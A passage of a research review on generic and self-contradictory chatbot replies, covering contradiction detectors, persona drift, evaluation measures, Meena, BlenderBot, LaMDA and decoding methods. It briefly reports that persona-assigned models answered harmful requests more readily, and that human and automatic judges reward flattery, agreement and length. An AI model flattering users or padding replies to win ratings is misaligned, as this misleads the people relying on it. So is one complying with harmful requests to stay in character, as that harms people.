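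Even the better detector raises many false alarms, because most turns contradict nothing. The conversations with chatbots contained 381 contradictions in 8,933 turns. The detector caught 74% of them, about 280, but it also wrongly flagged about 900 other turns, so only 24% of its flags were correct. False alarms matter less for re-ranking than they would for a test of honesty, because they usually only replace one acceptable reply with another.

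Nie and colleagues used the detector to re-rank replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and human judges counted the contradictions:

| Decoding | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable words | 31.8% | 25.6% |

These contradiction rates are far above normal because half of the conversations were taken from points where the chatbot had contradicted itself. Switching from beam search to sampling helped about as much as adding the detector to beam search. Beam search produces a list of near-identical candidates, so when the detector rejects one, most of the others contain the same contradiction.

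Both detectors check only what the chatbot says about itself. The reply that puts a user from Shanghai in Beijing contradicts what the user said, and neither detector would compare the two.

### Training against contradiction

Likelihood training shows a model only what people did say. Unlikelihood training also shows it replies to avoid, and lowers their probability. Li, Roller and colleagues took contradictory pairs from Welleck's collection and, for each word $y_t$ of the contradictory reply, added the penalty

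$$-\log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big).$$

If the model gives the wrong word a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.11. At 0.9 the penalty is 2.30, so training corrects the model most strongly when it is most confident of the wrong word.

After this training, the perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary Persona-Chat conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. Given a harmless reply and a contradictory one, the model assigned a higher probability to the harmless one 78% of the time, up from 18%. One example suggests that the model learned more than to avoid certain words. After "I do not like running though", "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 and "I despise running" 9.4. When the remark was changed to "I do like running though", the perplexities were 3.1 and 247.1.

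The gains were smaller when the model saw a full conversation instead of a single sentence. It preferred the non-contradictory reply 70% of the time, up from 37%. Nie and colleagues object that the work never counted contradictions in replies the model generated. This gap is serious because a model can rank two given sentences correctly and still write a third that contradicts both.

The same penalty also reduces copying. On Persona-Chat, the ordinary model copied 11.3% of the word sequences in its replies from its profile or the earlier conversation. Penalising copied and repeated sequences cut this share to 3.5%.

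*Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) used the detector as a reward for reinforcement learning. *MoCoRP* (2025), which presents a recent method of this kind, lists several successors to the 2019 work, including one that applies unlikelihood training to non-dialogue inference data. By 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues were using reinforcement learning over many turns to keep simulated people in character.

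Such rewards can bring back the empty replies that the other remedies are meant to prevent. A reward for avoiding contradiction favours "I don't know", which contradicts almost nothing, and a reward for entailing the profile favours reciting it. This isn't inevitable, since re-ranking in Welleck's test made the system choose the real human reply more often (37.3% of the time, up from 30.2%, on the examples about possessions). Nie and colleagues asked their judges to look only for contradictions, so their results don't show whether the re-ranked replies were less informative.

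### Drift in long conversations

A current assistant usually receives its persona as a written instruction before the conversation starts. It tends to follow the persona at first and gradually lose it, which researchers call persona drift. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each.

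The models drifted out of character as the conversations went on, and they drifted further when the user wanted help with tasks. Their answers became steadily more like those of the same model with no assigned character. This happened even though the longest conversation filled less than three-quarters of any model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Post-training gives an assistant a default character to return to, which the early networks of 2015 lacked.

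*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found drift within eight rounds and suggested that it happens because the opening instruction carries less weight relative to later text as the conversation grows. The interviews fit this explanation, because each question about the character puts the persona back into the recent text. The evidence from *Persistent Personas?* is limited because another language model did most of the scoring and 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat.

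The default character isn't fixed either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports an argument that the "assistant" is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from patterns in its training data. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction in three models' internal states that separates typical assistant behaviour from other behaviour. For each kind of subject, another model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing, but moved far from it in philosophical talk about AI and in therapy-like conversations, where contradictory advice can do harm. *ContextEcho* (2026) extends such tests to 23 models and to coding sessions, one of them 1,242 turns long.

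### When consistency is the wrong goal

Chatbots can also stick too closely to their early answers, which looks like the opposite of contradicting themselves. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that models did this when a request arrived in pieces, and some of the drop in performance appeared in conversations of only two turns. Splitting the request made the models' best attempts slightly worse, but it widened the gap between their best and worst attempts much more.

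One of the tasks shows how an early answer can mislead. The user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds, one message at a time, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before the last message, the sensible answer is three hours. Afterwards it is five, because melting leaves him only 12 an hour. A model that keeps its answer of three hours avoids contradicting itself but gets the problem wrong. The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, so later ones may do better.

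A contradiction detector would probably penalise a speaker for correcting "three hours" to "five hours". DECODE's detector compares the new turn with each old one, so it would find a conflict whatever the reason for the change. Nie and colleagues tie consistency to Grice's maxim of quality, but the same maxim requires speakers to withdraw a statement when they find it is mistaken. A listener can fairly object to a reversal only when it is unexplained, and none of these detectors checks for an explanation.

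Staying in character can also conflict with being useful or safe. In *Persistent Personas?*, models without a persona followed instructions better, and models with a persona improved as their characters faded during the interviews. The models with a persona were also more willing to answer harmful requests at first, but refused more of them as the conversation went on. Drift is a defect for someone who wants a faithful Lestat, but few users would want him to stay in character if that led the model to answer harmful requests.

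Consistency is also the wrong goal for simulating people. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 the first part of 300 real meetings and debates and had them write the next 30 turns for everyone present. An automatic judge scored the human continuations 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for cooperation. The models scored between 8.2 and 9.9 on both when simply told to write human-like conversation. People in real meetings wander off the subject, dodge questions and repeat themselves, which the simulated participants seldom do.

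This study counts repetition, misunderstanding and factual mistakes as consistency errors, along with self-contradiction, and its evidence on self-contradiction alone is poor. Five annotators found only about six logical contradictions in a sample of 1,080 turns, and the automatic judge's counts barely agreed with theirs. The judge's overall scores are more trustworthy, since they matched the annotators' scores about as closely as the annotators matched one another.

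Attempts to make the simulations more human overshot. Kamoi and colleagues listed ten inconsistent or uncooperative behaviours and told the models to include them as often as the preceding conversation did. GPT-4.1's consistency score fell to 1.3 when it wrote one turn at a time, but stayed at 9.3 when it wrote all 30 at once. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human conversations brought the one-turn score to 5.3, almost exactly the human figure, but for the wrong reason, as the model repeated itself far more than people do. In one simulated meeting, the participants did little but agree with each other, with replies such as "Exactly", "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay".

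## The view that the early models were too small

Serban and colleagues suggested that generic replies come partly from a shortage of data. Testing this required much larger networks and collections of conversation. Microsoft, Google and Facebook built chatbots on that scale between 2019 and 2022. The evidence from these chatbots depends on how the companies judged replies, because the automatic scores commonly used until then were poor measures of conversation quality.

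### Why overlap with a recorded reply misleads

BLEU and similar measures score a reply by the words it shares with the one a person gave. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone asks John what he wants to do tonight and John suggests a film. In the recorded answer, the first speaker declines and proposes something active. A model's answer, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is sensible and specific but has a BLEU score of zero.

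To compare automatic measures of reply quality with human ratings, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical help with Ubuntu, an operating system. They gathered five replies to each: one written by a person, one picked at random and three chosen or generated by dialogue systems. Volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5. On Twitter, the usual version of BLEU, an automatic measure, had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On Ubuntu, no automatic measure correlated reliably with the ratings. The volunteers agreed closely with one another, with a correlation of about 0.95 between the ratings from one half and the other.

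Even the weak correlation on Twitter came partly from punctuation and very common words. Removing them lowered the correlation for BLEU-2, the version based on single words and pairs, from 0.36 to 0.20. Measures that compare the meanings of words did no better. They gave a high score to a reply containing "i'm just so happy for you", sent to someone who had never felt sadder. The study covers only 100 replies per collection, and BLEU was designed for whole collections rather than single replies. Still, the results give good reason to doubt the BLEU gains from mutual information re-ranking and speaker vectors, which were mostly less than one point out of a hundred.

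Csaky and colleagues kept training a transformer on DailyDialog long after it had begun to overfit, memorising the training conversations and getting worse at predicting new ones. Its error on held-out conversations was lowest after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps, but most of the automatic measures kept improving until about step 100,000 and then levelled off. BLEU on single words rose from 0.14 at the point of lowest error to 0.33 after 150 passes through the data. The overfitted replies may have been better, but only human ratings could settle that. The training and test conversations share many identical messages, so a model could also raise its score by memorising the answers.

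### A measure that penalises vagueness

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked human judges whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. A reply that was confusing, factually wrong or inconsistent with an earlier turn counted as neither sensible nor specific. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

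The researchers showed that both questions were needed by testing a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot from 2019. None of the program's replies was specific, so its SSA was 35%. DialoGPT's was 51%, since 39% of its replies were specific. People answering the same messages scored 94% for sensibleness and 69% for specificity, so human replies are often generic too.

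Across several chatbots and a human comparison, SSA accounted for 96% of the variation in how often judges called replies human-like. But specificity is harder to judge than sensibleness, and judges agreed on it only 66% of the time. SSA also scores each reply alone, so it can't detect whether a model's replies are all alike.

### DialoGPT and Meena

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained transformers with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used 147 million Reddit exchanges, or 1.8 billion words. They also removed exchanges with bland replies, in which at least 90% of the three-word strings had occurred more than 1,000 times. Such replies made up about 1% of the data.

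Judges compared the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT with an earlier Microsoft chatbot, a sequence-to-sequence model based on the mutual information work of Li and colleagues and trained on Twitter. They found DialoGPT's reply more informative in 77% of comparisons and the older system's in 19%. The two systems also differed in network type, data source and filtering, so the gap can't be credited to size alone. Comparing the 345- and 762-million models tests the effect of size better, and there the judges were almost evenly split, at 48% to 47%. Re-ranking the smaller model's replies with a reverse model helped more, with judges finding the re-ranked replies more informative by 54% to 41%. So the mutual information score was still useful after the model and its data had grown.

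With beam search, DialoGPT also scored higher than people on BLEU, 7.9 to 7.5, on one set of 6,000 test messages. Zhang and colleagues do not take this to mean that its replies were more realistic. A person gives one particular reply, which may share little with other people's. A model trained to produce the most likely reply tends to give one near the middle of all the good ones, which overlaps a little with each. BLEU can therefore reward the averaging that produces generic replies.

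Adiwardana and colleagues at Google ran a bolder test with Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. They used ordinary likelihood training on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, Meena reached an SSA of 72%, compared with 56% for CleverBot, 48% for DialoGPT and 86% for people talking to each other. DialoGPT's score may be too low, because Microsoft had not released its decoding program or reverse model and the Google researchers had to write their own decoder.

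The researchers also trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the length of training and other settings, and plotted each version's SSA against its perplexity. The better a version predicted recorded conversation, the higher its SSA, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. This is the strongest evidence for the view that early models were too weak. It also counts against Vinyals and Le's complaint that next-step prediction is the wrong objective, since the versions that were better at that task gave more sensible and specific replies. But all the versions learned from the same data and chose their replies in the same way, by sampling 20 candidates and returning the most probable. The researchers also say that the trend may not continue at lower perplexities.

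Although the 72% version of Meena predicted text well, in about a third of conversations it began to repeat earlier turns towards the end. In one of the worst cases, a user asked "are you lying to me?" and Meena answered that it would love to go to Japan too, then said nearly the same thing in its next three turns. Tuning the sampling raised SSA to 74%, and a rule that discards candidate replies sharing long strings with earlier turns raised it to 79%. Together, these changes closed half the gap between Meena and people without a larger model.

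### BlenderBot and the limits of size

Facebook's BlenderBot allows a more direct comparison because Roller, Dinan and colleagues changed one factor at a time (*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, 2020). They trained models with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters on Reddit, the larger two on 1.5 billion comments. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on much smaller collections of conversations written by paid workers, which emphasise personality, knowledge and empathy. Judges read two whole conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to at length.

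The simplest change, a minimum reply length, had the largest effect. Beam search tends to produce short replies, so the researchers blocked the marker that ends a reply until the reply had at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). In conversations that the 2.7-billion-parameter model held with itself, judges preferred the version with this rule to the version without it 83% of the time. A minimum of five tokens made almost no difference, and a minimum of 40 did no better than 20.

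The table gives results from conversations with people. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the BlenderBot version, either to Meena or to a person:

| BlenderBot version | Preferred to Meena | Preferred to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum length | 50% | 21% |
| 2.7 billion, minimum length, not fine-tuned | 53% | 36% |
| 90 million, fine-tuned, minimum length | 61% | 42% |
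| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, minimum length | 67% | 45% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, minimum length | 75% | 49% |

A model with about one-thirtieth of Meena's parameters beat Meena, and the largest model did no better than the middle one. When judges compared the largest and middle models directly, they preferred the middle one 56% of the time, even though the largest had lower perplexity on Reddit (12.2 against 13.3). The link Google found between perplexity and human ratings for Meena therefore does not hold for models that differ in fine-tuning and decoding.

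The gain from fine-tuning supports this view's claim that poor data was part of the problem, since Reddit threads are group discussions and the paid workers wrote two-way conversations. The minimum length adds no knowledge or training, so its effect suggests that the model could already write replies people liked and that the usual search was stopping too soon. But judges may simply like longer replies. The average length rose from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, slightly above the 18.0 of people talking to each other, and the study can't separate the effect of the added content from the effect of length.

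Roller and colleagues acknowledge that the model's near-tie with people overstates how good it is. The conversations were short, began with "Hi!" and mostly stayed on shallow subjects. Judges also read them separately, so they couldn't notice that the model used the same phrases with everyone. In 100 conversations, the 2.7-billion-parameter model used "do you have" 110 times and "have any hobbies" 34 times. In the same number of turns, people used the first phrase six times and never used the second. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of overused phrases, cut these counts but did not make judges find the model more engaging, though a person who talked to it every day would probably have noticed the difference.

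The model also invented facts. When asked about Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish AI researcher, it described an Italian footballer. A version that searched Wikipedia identified him correctly, but judges preferred the version without it, probably because their conversations seldom needed facts and the Wikipedia version sometimes used them in the wrong place. The 2.7-billion-parameter model often changed the subject instead of going deeper, which makes gaps in its knowledge hard to notice in a short chat.

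### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Two years later, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, asked the same questions of much larger models. Google's LaMDA models had 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and learned from 1.56 trillion words of conversation and web pages, nearly 40 times as many as Meena. They found that SSA was no longer demanding enough, because nearly empty replies could still count as specific. Examples are "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" in reply to "I love Eurovision", and "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" in reply to a question about throwing. The researchers therefore added a third question, whether a reply is interesting, meaning that it would catch someone's attention or is unexpected, witty or insightful.

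Size alone generally raised all three scores, and fine-tuning raised them further at every size. For the fine-tuning, paid workers rated replies from 6,400 conversations. The model learned to predict the ratings, and the researchers used its predictions to choose among candidate replies and to select 800,000 good turns from the original training data for further training. The fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model's replies made sense 92.3% of the time. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a model without fine-tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match that. The fine-tuned model also scored higher than the paid workers on interestingness, though the workers had little incentive to be interesting.

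LaMDA is good evidence that size and fine-tuning together remove most plainly generic replies. It also supports the view that models lack knowledge, because specific replies give a model more chances to be wrong. When asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first replied, before searching, that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. But Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s, and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. After two searches, it correctly said that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. With search, 73.2% of LaMDA's replies about the outside world were traceable to known sources.

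Training for accuracy could also make a reply less informative. When a user planning a trip asked for cool places in Canada, the model without fine-tuning named Banff National Park and Lake Louise. The fine-tuned model replied that there was "so much to talk about when it comes to Canada" and asked what the user liked doing, which may be a sensible question, but it named no places. This exchange is one of a few selected examples, so it doesn't show how common the trade-off was.

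ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought large models post-trained on example answers and human preferences to the general public. OpenAI published neither its size nor an SSA score, so we can't use its success to separate the effect of size from that of post-training. BlenderBot and LaMDA remain the better evidence on that question.

### What current judges reward

Since then, the main test has moved from small talk to general assistance. In an arena, a user sends a message, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site ranks the models from these votes. Researchers also use language models as judges, and they train reward models on human preferences to score replies and guide post-training.

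People do tend to vote for specific replies. In *PRISM-X* (2026), specificity predicted which reply people ranked best, with an odds ratio of 1.33 (1 means no association). Flattery and undue agreement also predicted it (1.18), as did each extra 100 characters of length (1.15). A long, agreeable reply might therefore do well while adding little, although "I don't know" would do badly.

Several other studies link reply length to human ratings. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer reply won 72% of 999 votes between replies of different lengths. The models' typical reply length correlated with their human ratings at 0.78, slightly better than their combined benchmark results (0.73). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued with what they rated highly. Ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey had not asked about. Refusals and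 disclaimers lowered ratings, so admitting ignorance may lose a model votes.

Presentation matters too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models in an arena backed by the French government, and found that the two most stable correlates of winning were bold text and varied vocabulary. A preference for varied vocabulary would have counted against the repetitive models of 2015. The arena's account, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that stylistic bias is hard to separate from genuine preference, since users may find a well-organised reply easier to use. The evidence on length is also mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence in its preference data.

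Automatic judges agree with people about which models are better. Of the benchmarks in *RSI Arena*, the two that use a language model to rate chat replies came closest to the human ratings, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 across ten models. These are far higher than BLEU's correlations in 2016, although they compare whole models rather than single replies. But automatic judges can exaggerate people's tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on replies altered to be longer, more structured or heavier in jargon, and found that both favoured the altered replies in ways that did not match human preferences. Post-training that relies on such scores could teach an assistant to pad its replies.

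People's preference for longer replies depends on how researchers run the comparison. In *SocialArena* (2026), people compared short role-play replies against detailed criteria and justified every choice, and the longer reply won only 51% of the time. The kind of reply, the criteria and the required justifications all differ from the usual arena, so it is unclear which of them removed the advantage of length.

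## Whether the fault lies in the model's probabilities or in how a reply is picked

Suppose 1,000 people have answered the same message. Forty of them wrote "I don't know", and the other 960 each wrote a different, specific reply. A perfect model of these people would give "I don't know" a probability of 0.04 and each specific reply a probability of 0.001. A system that always returns the most probable reply would then say "I don't know" every time, although 96% of people said something specific. A system that samples replies according to these probabilities would say it 4% of the time, as people do. Both systems use the same model, so a chatbot can give only empty replies even when its probabilities are correct.

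The stock reply could be much rarer and still win. If all the specific replies differ, two people out of 1,000 are enough to make "I don't know" the most probable reply. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out a general version (MAP is a technical name for picking the most probable output). They imagine $N$ equally likely good outputs and a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data spread evenly over ten bad ones. A bad output becomes the most probable when $\varepsilon/10 > (1-\varepsilon)/N$, which means

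$$\varepsilon > \frac{10}{N+10}.$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations, bad outputs must make up a third of the data before one of them becomes the most probable output. If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ possible abstracts, bad outputs need to make up only about eight parts in $10^{30}$. Open-domain dialogue is much closer to the second case in its number of good outputs.

The case combines two of the rival explanations. The problem arises only when a message has many good replies, as the one-to-many view says, and the system returns only the most probable one, which Li and colleagues objected to when they proposed the mutual information score.

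Sampling has the opposite weakness. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. The most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. A sampled story has ten on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper puts this chance at $10^{-100}$, but that is the chance that every word is wrong.) So if one way of picking replies fails, we can infer little about the model until we have tried the other.

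### Finding the output a model really ranks first

Beam search can miss a model's most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify that output in neural machine translation. Trying every output is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more translations of 20 words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a partial output can only become less probable as it grows, so their exact search can abandon any partial output that is less probable than the beam search result. Whenever the search finds a more probable finished output, that output's probability becomes the new threshold.

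In the earlier example, "At work" has a probability of 0.19 as a reply to "Where were you?" Every reply that opens with "nowhere" (0.10), "I was" (0.12) or "at home" (0.105) is already less probable than that, so a few steps are enough to prove that "At work" is the most probable reply.

Stahlberg and Byrne applied this to a transformer that translated 2,169 English sentences into German:

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable output | Returned an empty translation |
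|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. Beam search did well only because it usually missed the most probable translation. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, that translation was almost always empty. Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because the model then tended to rank other short ones first. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, however, exact search scored 37.9 against 37.0 for beam search, on the 48% of sentences they used for this test. The model could therefore rank translations of the right length sensibly, but it went wrong when comparing long translations with short ones.

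An empty translation is never correct, so a model that ranks it as the most probable output seems to have the wrong probabilities. But noise in the training data could also cause this, since a few empty translations would be enough to make the empty output the most probable. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) removed every pair with an empty side from the training data. A perfect model of that data would never return an empty translation, but the trained model did so for 52.5% of 200 German test sentences with a beam of 512.

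The error is real but tiny. The model gave the empty translation an average log-probability of −9.41, or about one chance in 12,000. A sampler would hardly ever produce it. It wins only because the correct translation is also improbable, as any particular long sentence is. Shi and colleagues found two causes:

- **Label smoothing** slightly lowers the probability of every correct word, and a long sentence pays that cost at every step. A 20-word translation would have a log-probability of about −10.2 with smoothing, below that of the empty one, and −8.0 without it, above that of the empty one (−8.94). Turning smoothing off reduced empty translations from 52.5% to 43.0%.
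- **The shared end marker** closes every training sentence, so the network learns that it is common and gives it some probability even at the start. With a separate end marker for each sentence length, only 2.5% of translations were empty.

*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also found that label smoothing usually increases how often the empty output scores higher than the beam search result. Output layers that can give a word a probability of exactly zero had the opposite effect.

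### Tasks with one right answer

If neural networks were simply bad at assigning probabilities to text, they should fail in the same way on easier tasks. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, tested this on word inflection in 90 languages. The network reads a word and a grammatical description, such as German "Bruder" (brother) and "genitive plural", and writes the inflected form, "Brüder". Nearly every input has one right answer. The transformer never gave the empty string the highest probability, and greedy decoding failed to find its most probable output only 0.68% of the time. A neural hidden Markov model gave the empty string the highest probability 2.03% of the time.

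Two explanations fit this result. Inflection has one right answer while translation has many, and inflection may also need far less training data. The hidden Markov model's results support the second explanation, because its rate of empty outputs was 8.65% for languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples and almost zero for those with at least 10,000. For Zarma, which had 56 examples, the empty string ranked first for 81% of test words. Forster and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

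*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* uses the same architecture to compare translation with grammar correction, which leaves less room for choice. Translation quality fell sharply with beams wider than about four, while correction quality levelled off at a beam of ten without falling. The correction model gave its best output 40% of the total probability on average, whereas even 1,000 candidate translations seldom covered half. None of these models used label smoothing, so smoothing can't be the whole cause of the drop in translation quality.

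The same pattern appears in large language models. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, to each of 1,000 instructions. That response was empty for 70.7% of them. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on example answers. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with one answer. In the fine-tuned versions, the empty responses generally followed open-ended questions, the kind most like conversation.

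Good outputs were often only slightly less probable than the bad one ranked first. Given a Chinese headline about a bomb in Thailand, a translation model ranked the empty output first, with a log-probability of −7.91. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had −9.60, making it about a fifth as probable. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of the output, the most probable translations and short stories were nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient, though they could search this way only up to 12 tokens. For LLaMA-7B, they used a second network to steer beam search away from poor outputs, and human raters preferred the results to those of ordinary beam search by 55.0% to 30.5%.

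### Sampling without the tail

The most probable text is often bad, but Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that sampling from the whole vocabulary also produces bad text, because it occasionally draws one of the many unlikely words. If one draw in 100 is unsuitable, 63% of 100-word passages will contain at least one unsuitable word, which then affects the choice of every word after it.

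Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to total one, and draws a word from the set. In the "Where were you?" example with $p = 0.8$, the system keeps "I", "at" and "nowhere", which total 0.85, and draws them with probabilities of 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12. The set shrinks when a few words hold most of the probability and grows when it is spread over many, whereas top-k sampling always keeps the same number of words.

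Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 openings of web pages. They measured the perplexity of each continuation according to GPT-2 itself, and how often it ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times:

| Text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all words | 22.73 | 0.22% |
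| Top-k sampling (40 words) | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling ($p = 0.95$) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Text sampled from a perfect model would, on average, be as probable under that model as human text. GPT-2's own samples were less probable than human text, with a perplexity of 22.73 against 12.38, so its probabilities were wrong. The low perplexity of beam search doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong, because even a perfect model's most probable text would be far more predictable than what people usually write.

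Nucleus sampling also scored best on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities (0.97, against 0.67 for sampling from all words). But this measure gives a score near zero to any method that excludes some words, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed a tenth of the full distribution back in for the test. The text they scored therefore differed slightly from what nucleus sampling produces.

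"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" conjectures that human text is never the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, as Grice's maxims suggest. It concludes that larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to solve the problem. The example of the 1,000 replies supports this conclusion for systems that return the most probable output, since even a perfect model fails when used that way. The example doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that such models are "forced to favor the lowest common denominator", because a perfect model's samples would be as informative as people's replies.

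*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later explained why cutting off unlikely words works. Suppose a model gives every word at least 90% of its true probability. If a word is impossible at some point, the true probabilities of the other words sum to one, so the model gives them at least 0.9 in total and the impossible word at most 0.1. Discarding every word to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 or less therefore removes all the impossible ones. In general, if the model underestimates log-probabilities by at most $\delta$, a threshold of $1 - e^{-\delta}$ is enough.

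Some of the errors in the model's probabilities have been traced to the network's last layer, which has to score tens of thousands of words from only about a thousand input numbers. It therefore can't represent every possible set of probabilities.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the model gives even one word a tenth of its true probability, the safe threshold rises to 0.9, which would discard almost everything. The theorem explains why a cut-off helps but not why popular settings work as well as they do. The theorem also covers only impossible words, and "I don't know" is almost always a possible reply. Nucleus sampling makes replies less dull because it draws words at random, and the cut-off only makes the draws safe. If $p$ is very low, the most probable word alone fills the set, so the method becomes greedy decoding.

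### Even and uneven information

Beam search still works well for translation, although it misses the optimum so often. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, propose that its errors help in a systematic way. They define the surprisal of a word as its negative log-probability, so an expected word has a low surprisal. They then prove that beam search is an exact search for a different goal, which is high probability minus a very heavy penalty for any step that is more surprising than it has to be. For greedy decoding, the penalty is

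$$\sum_t \big(u_t - \min u_t\big)^2,$$

where $u_t$ is the surprisal of the word chosen at step $t$ and $\min u_t$ is the lowest surprisal available there. An empty translation has one very surprising step, the end marker at the start, so the penalty excludes it.

Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis in psycholinguistics called uniform information density, which holds that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional "that" signals the start of a clause, so the next word carries less information. In their translation tests, BLEU was higher when surprisal varied less within sentences. Without a penalty for uneven surprisal, BLEU fell from 36.4 with a beam of five to 14.7 with a beam of 500, while the best version with such penalties still scored 36.4 at 500.

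The idea doesn't carry over well to conversation. In *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023) used GPT-2 to generate replies to 7,500 Persona-Chat conversations, with greedy decoding and several kinds of sampling. Human replies spread information less evenly than the model's under every method. Overall, evenness showed no relation to human ratings of how relevant or interesting a reply was, or how well it kept the conversation going. Among replies with unusually low or high average surprisal, uneven ones tended to be rated higher, though some of these groups had two dozen replies or fewer.

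The difference probably arises because a translator has to convey a fixed amount of information and can only choose how to spread it, while someone in conversation also decides how much to say. Every word in "I don't know" is easy to predict, so the reply's surprisal is very even. A penalty on uneven surprisal would therefore remove empty strings but leave generic replies alone.

### Scoring "I don't know" against the recorded reply

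These studies mostly concern translation and web text. The comparison that Khayrallah and Sedoc made between "I don't know." and the recorded reply tests dialogue models directly. They call the share of messages on which the recorded reply scores higher Relative Utterance Quantity, after Grice's maxim. They measured it for models trained on DailyDialog with and without the entropy filter of Csaky and colleagues, applied to the replies. The table gives the opposite share, so lower is better, together with human ratings out of five for 100 messages:

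| Model | "I don't know." scored higher, training messages | Same, unseen messages | Interestingness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 71.5% | 87.8% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Filtered data | 62.1% | 84.5% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Tuned settings | 4.7% | 64.3% | 2.7 | 3.8 |
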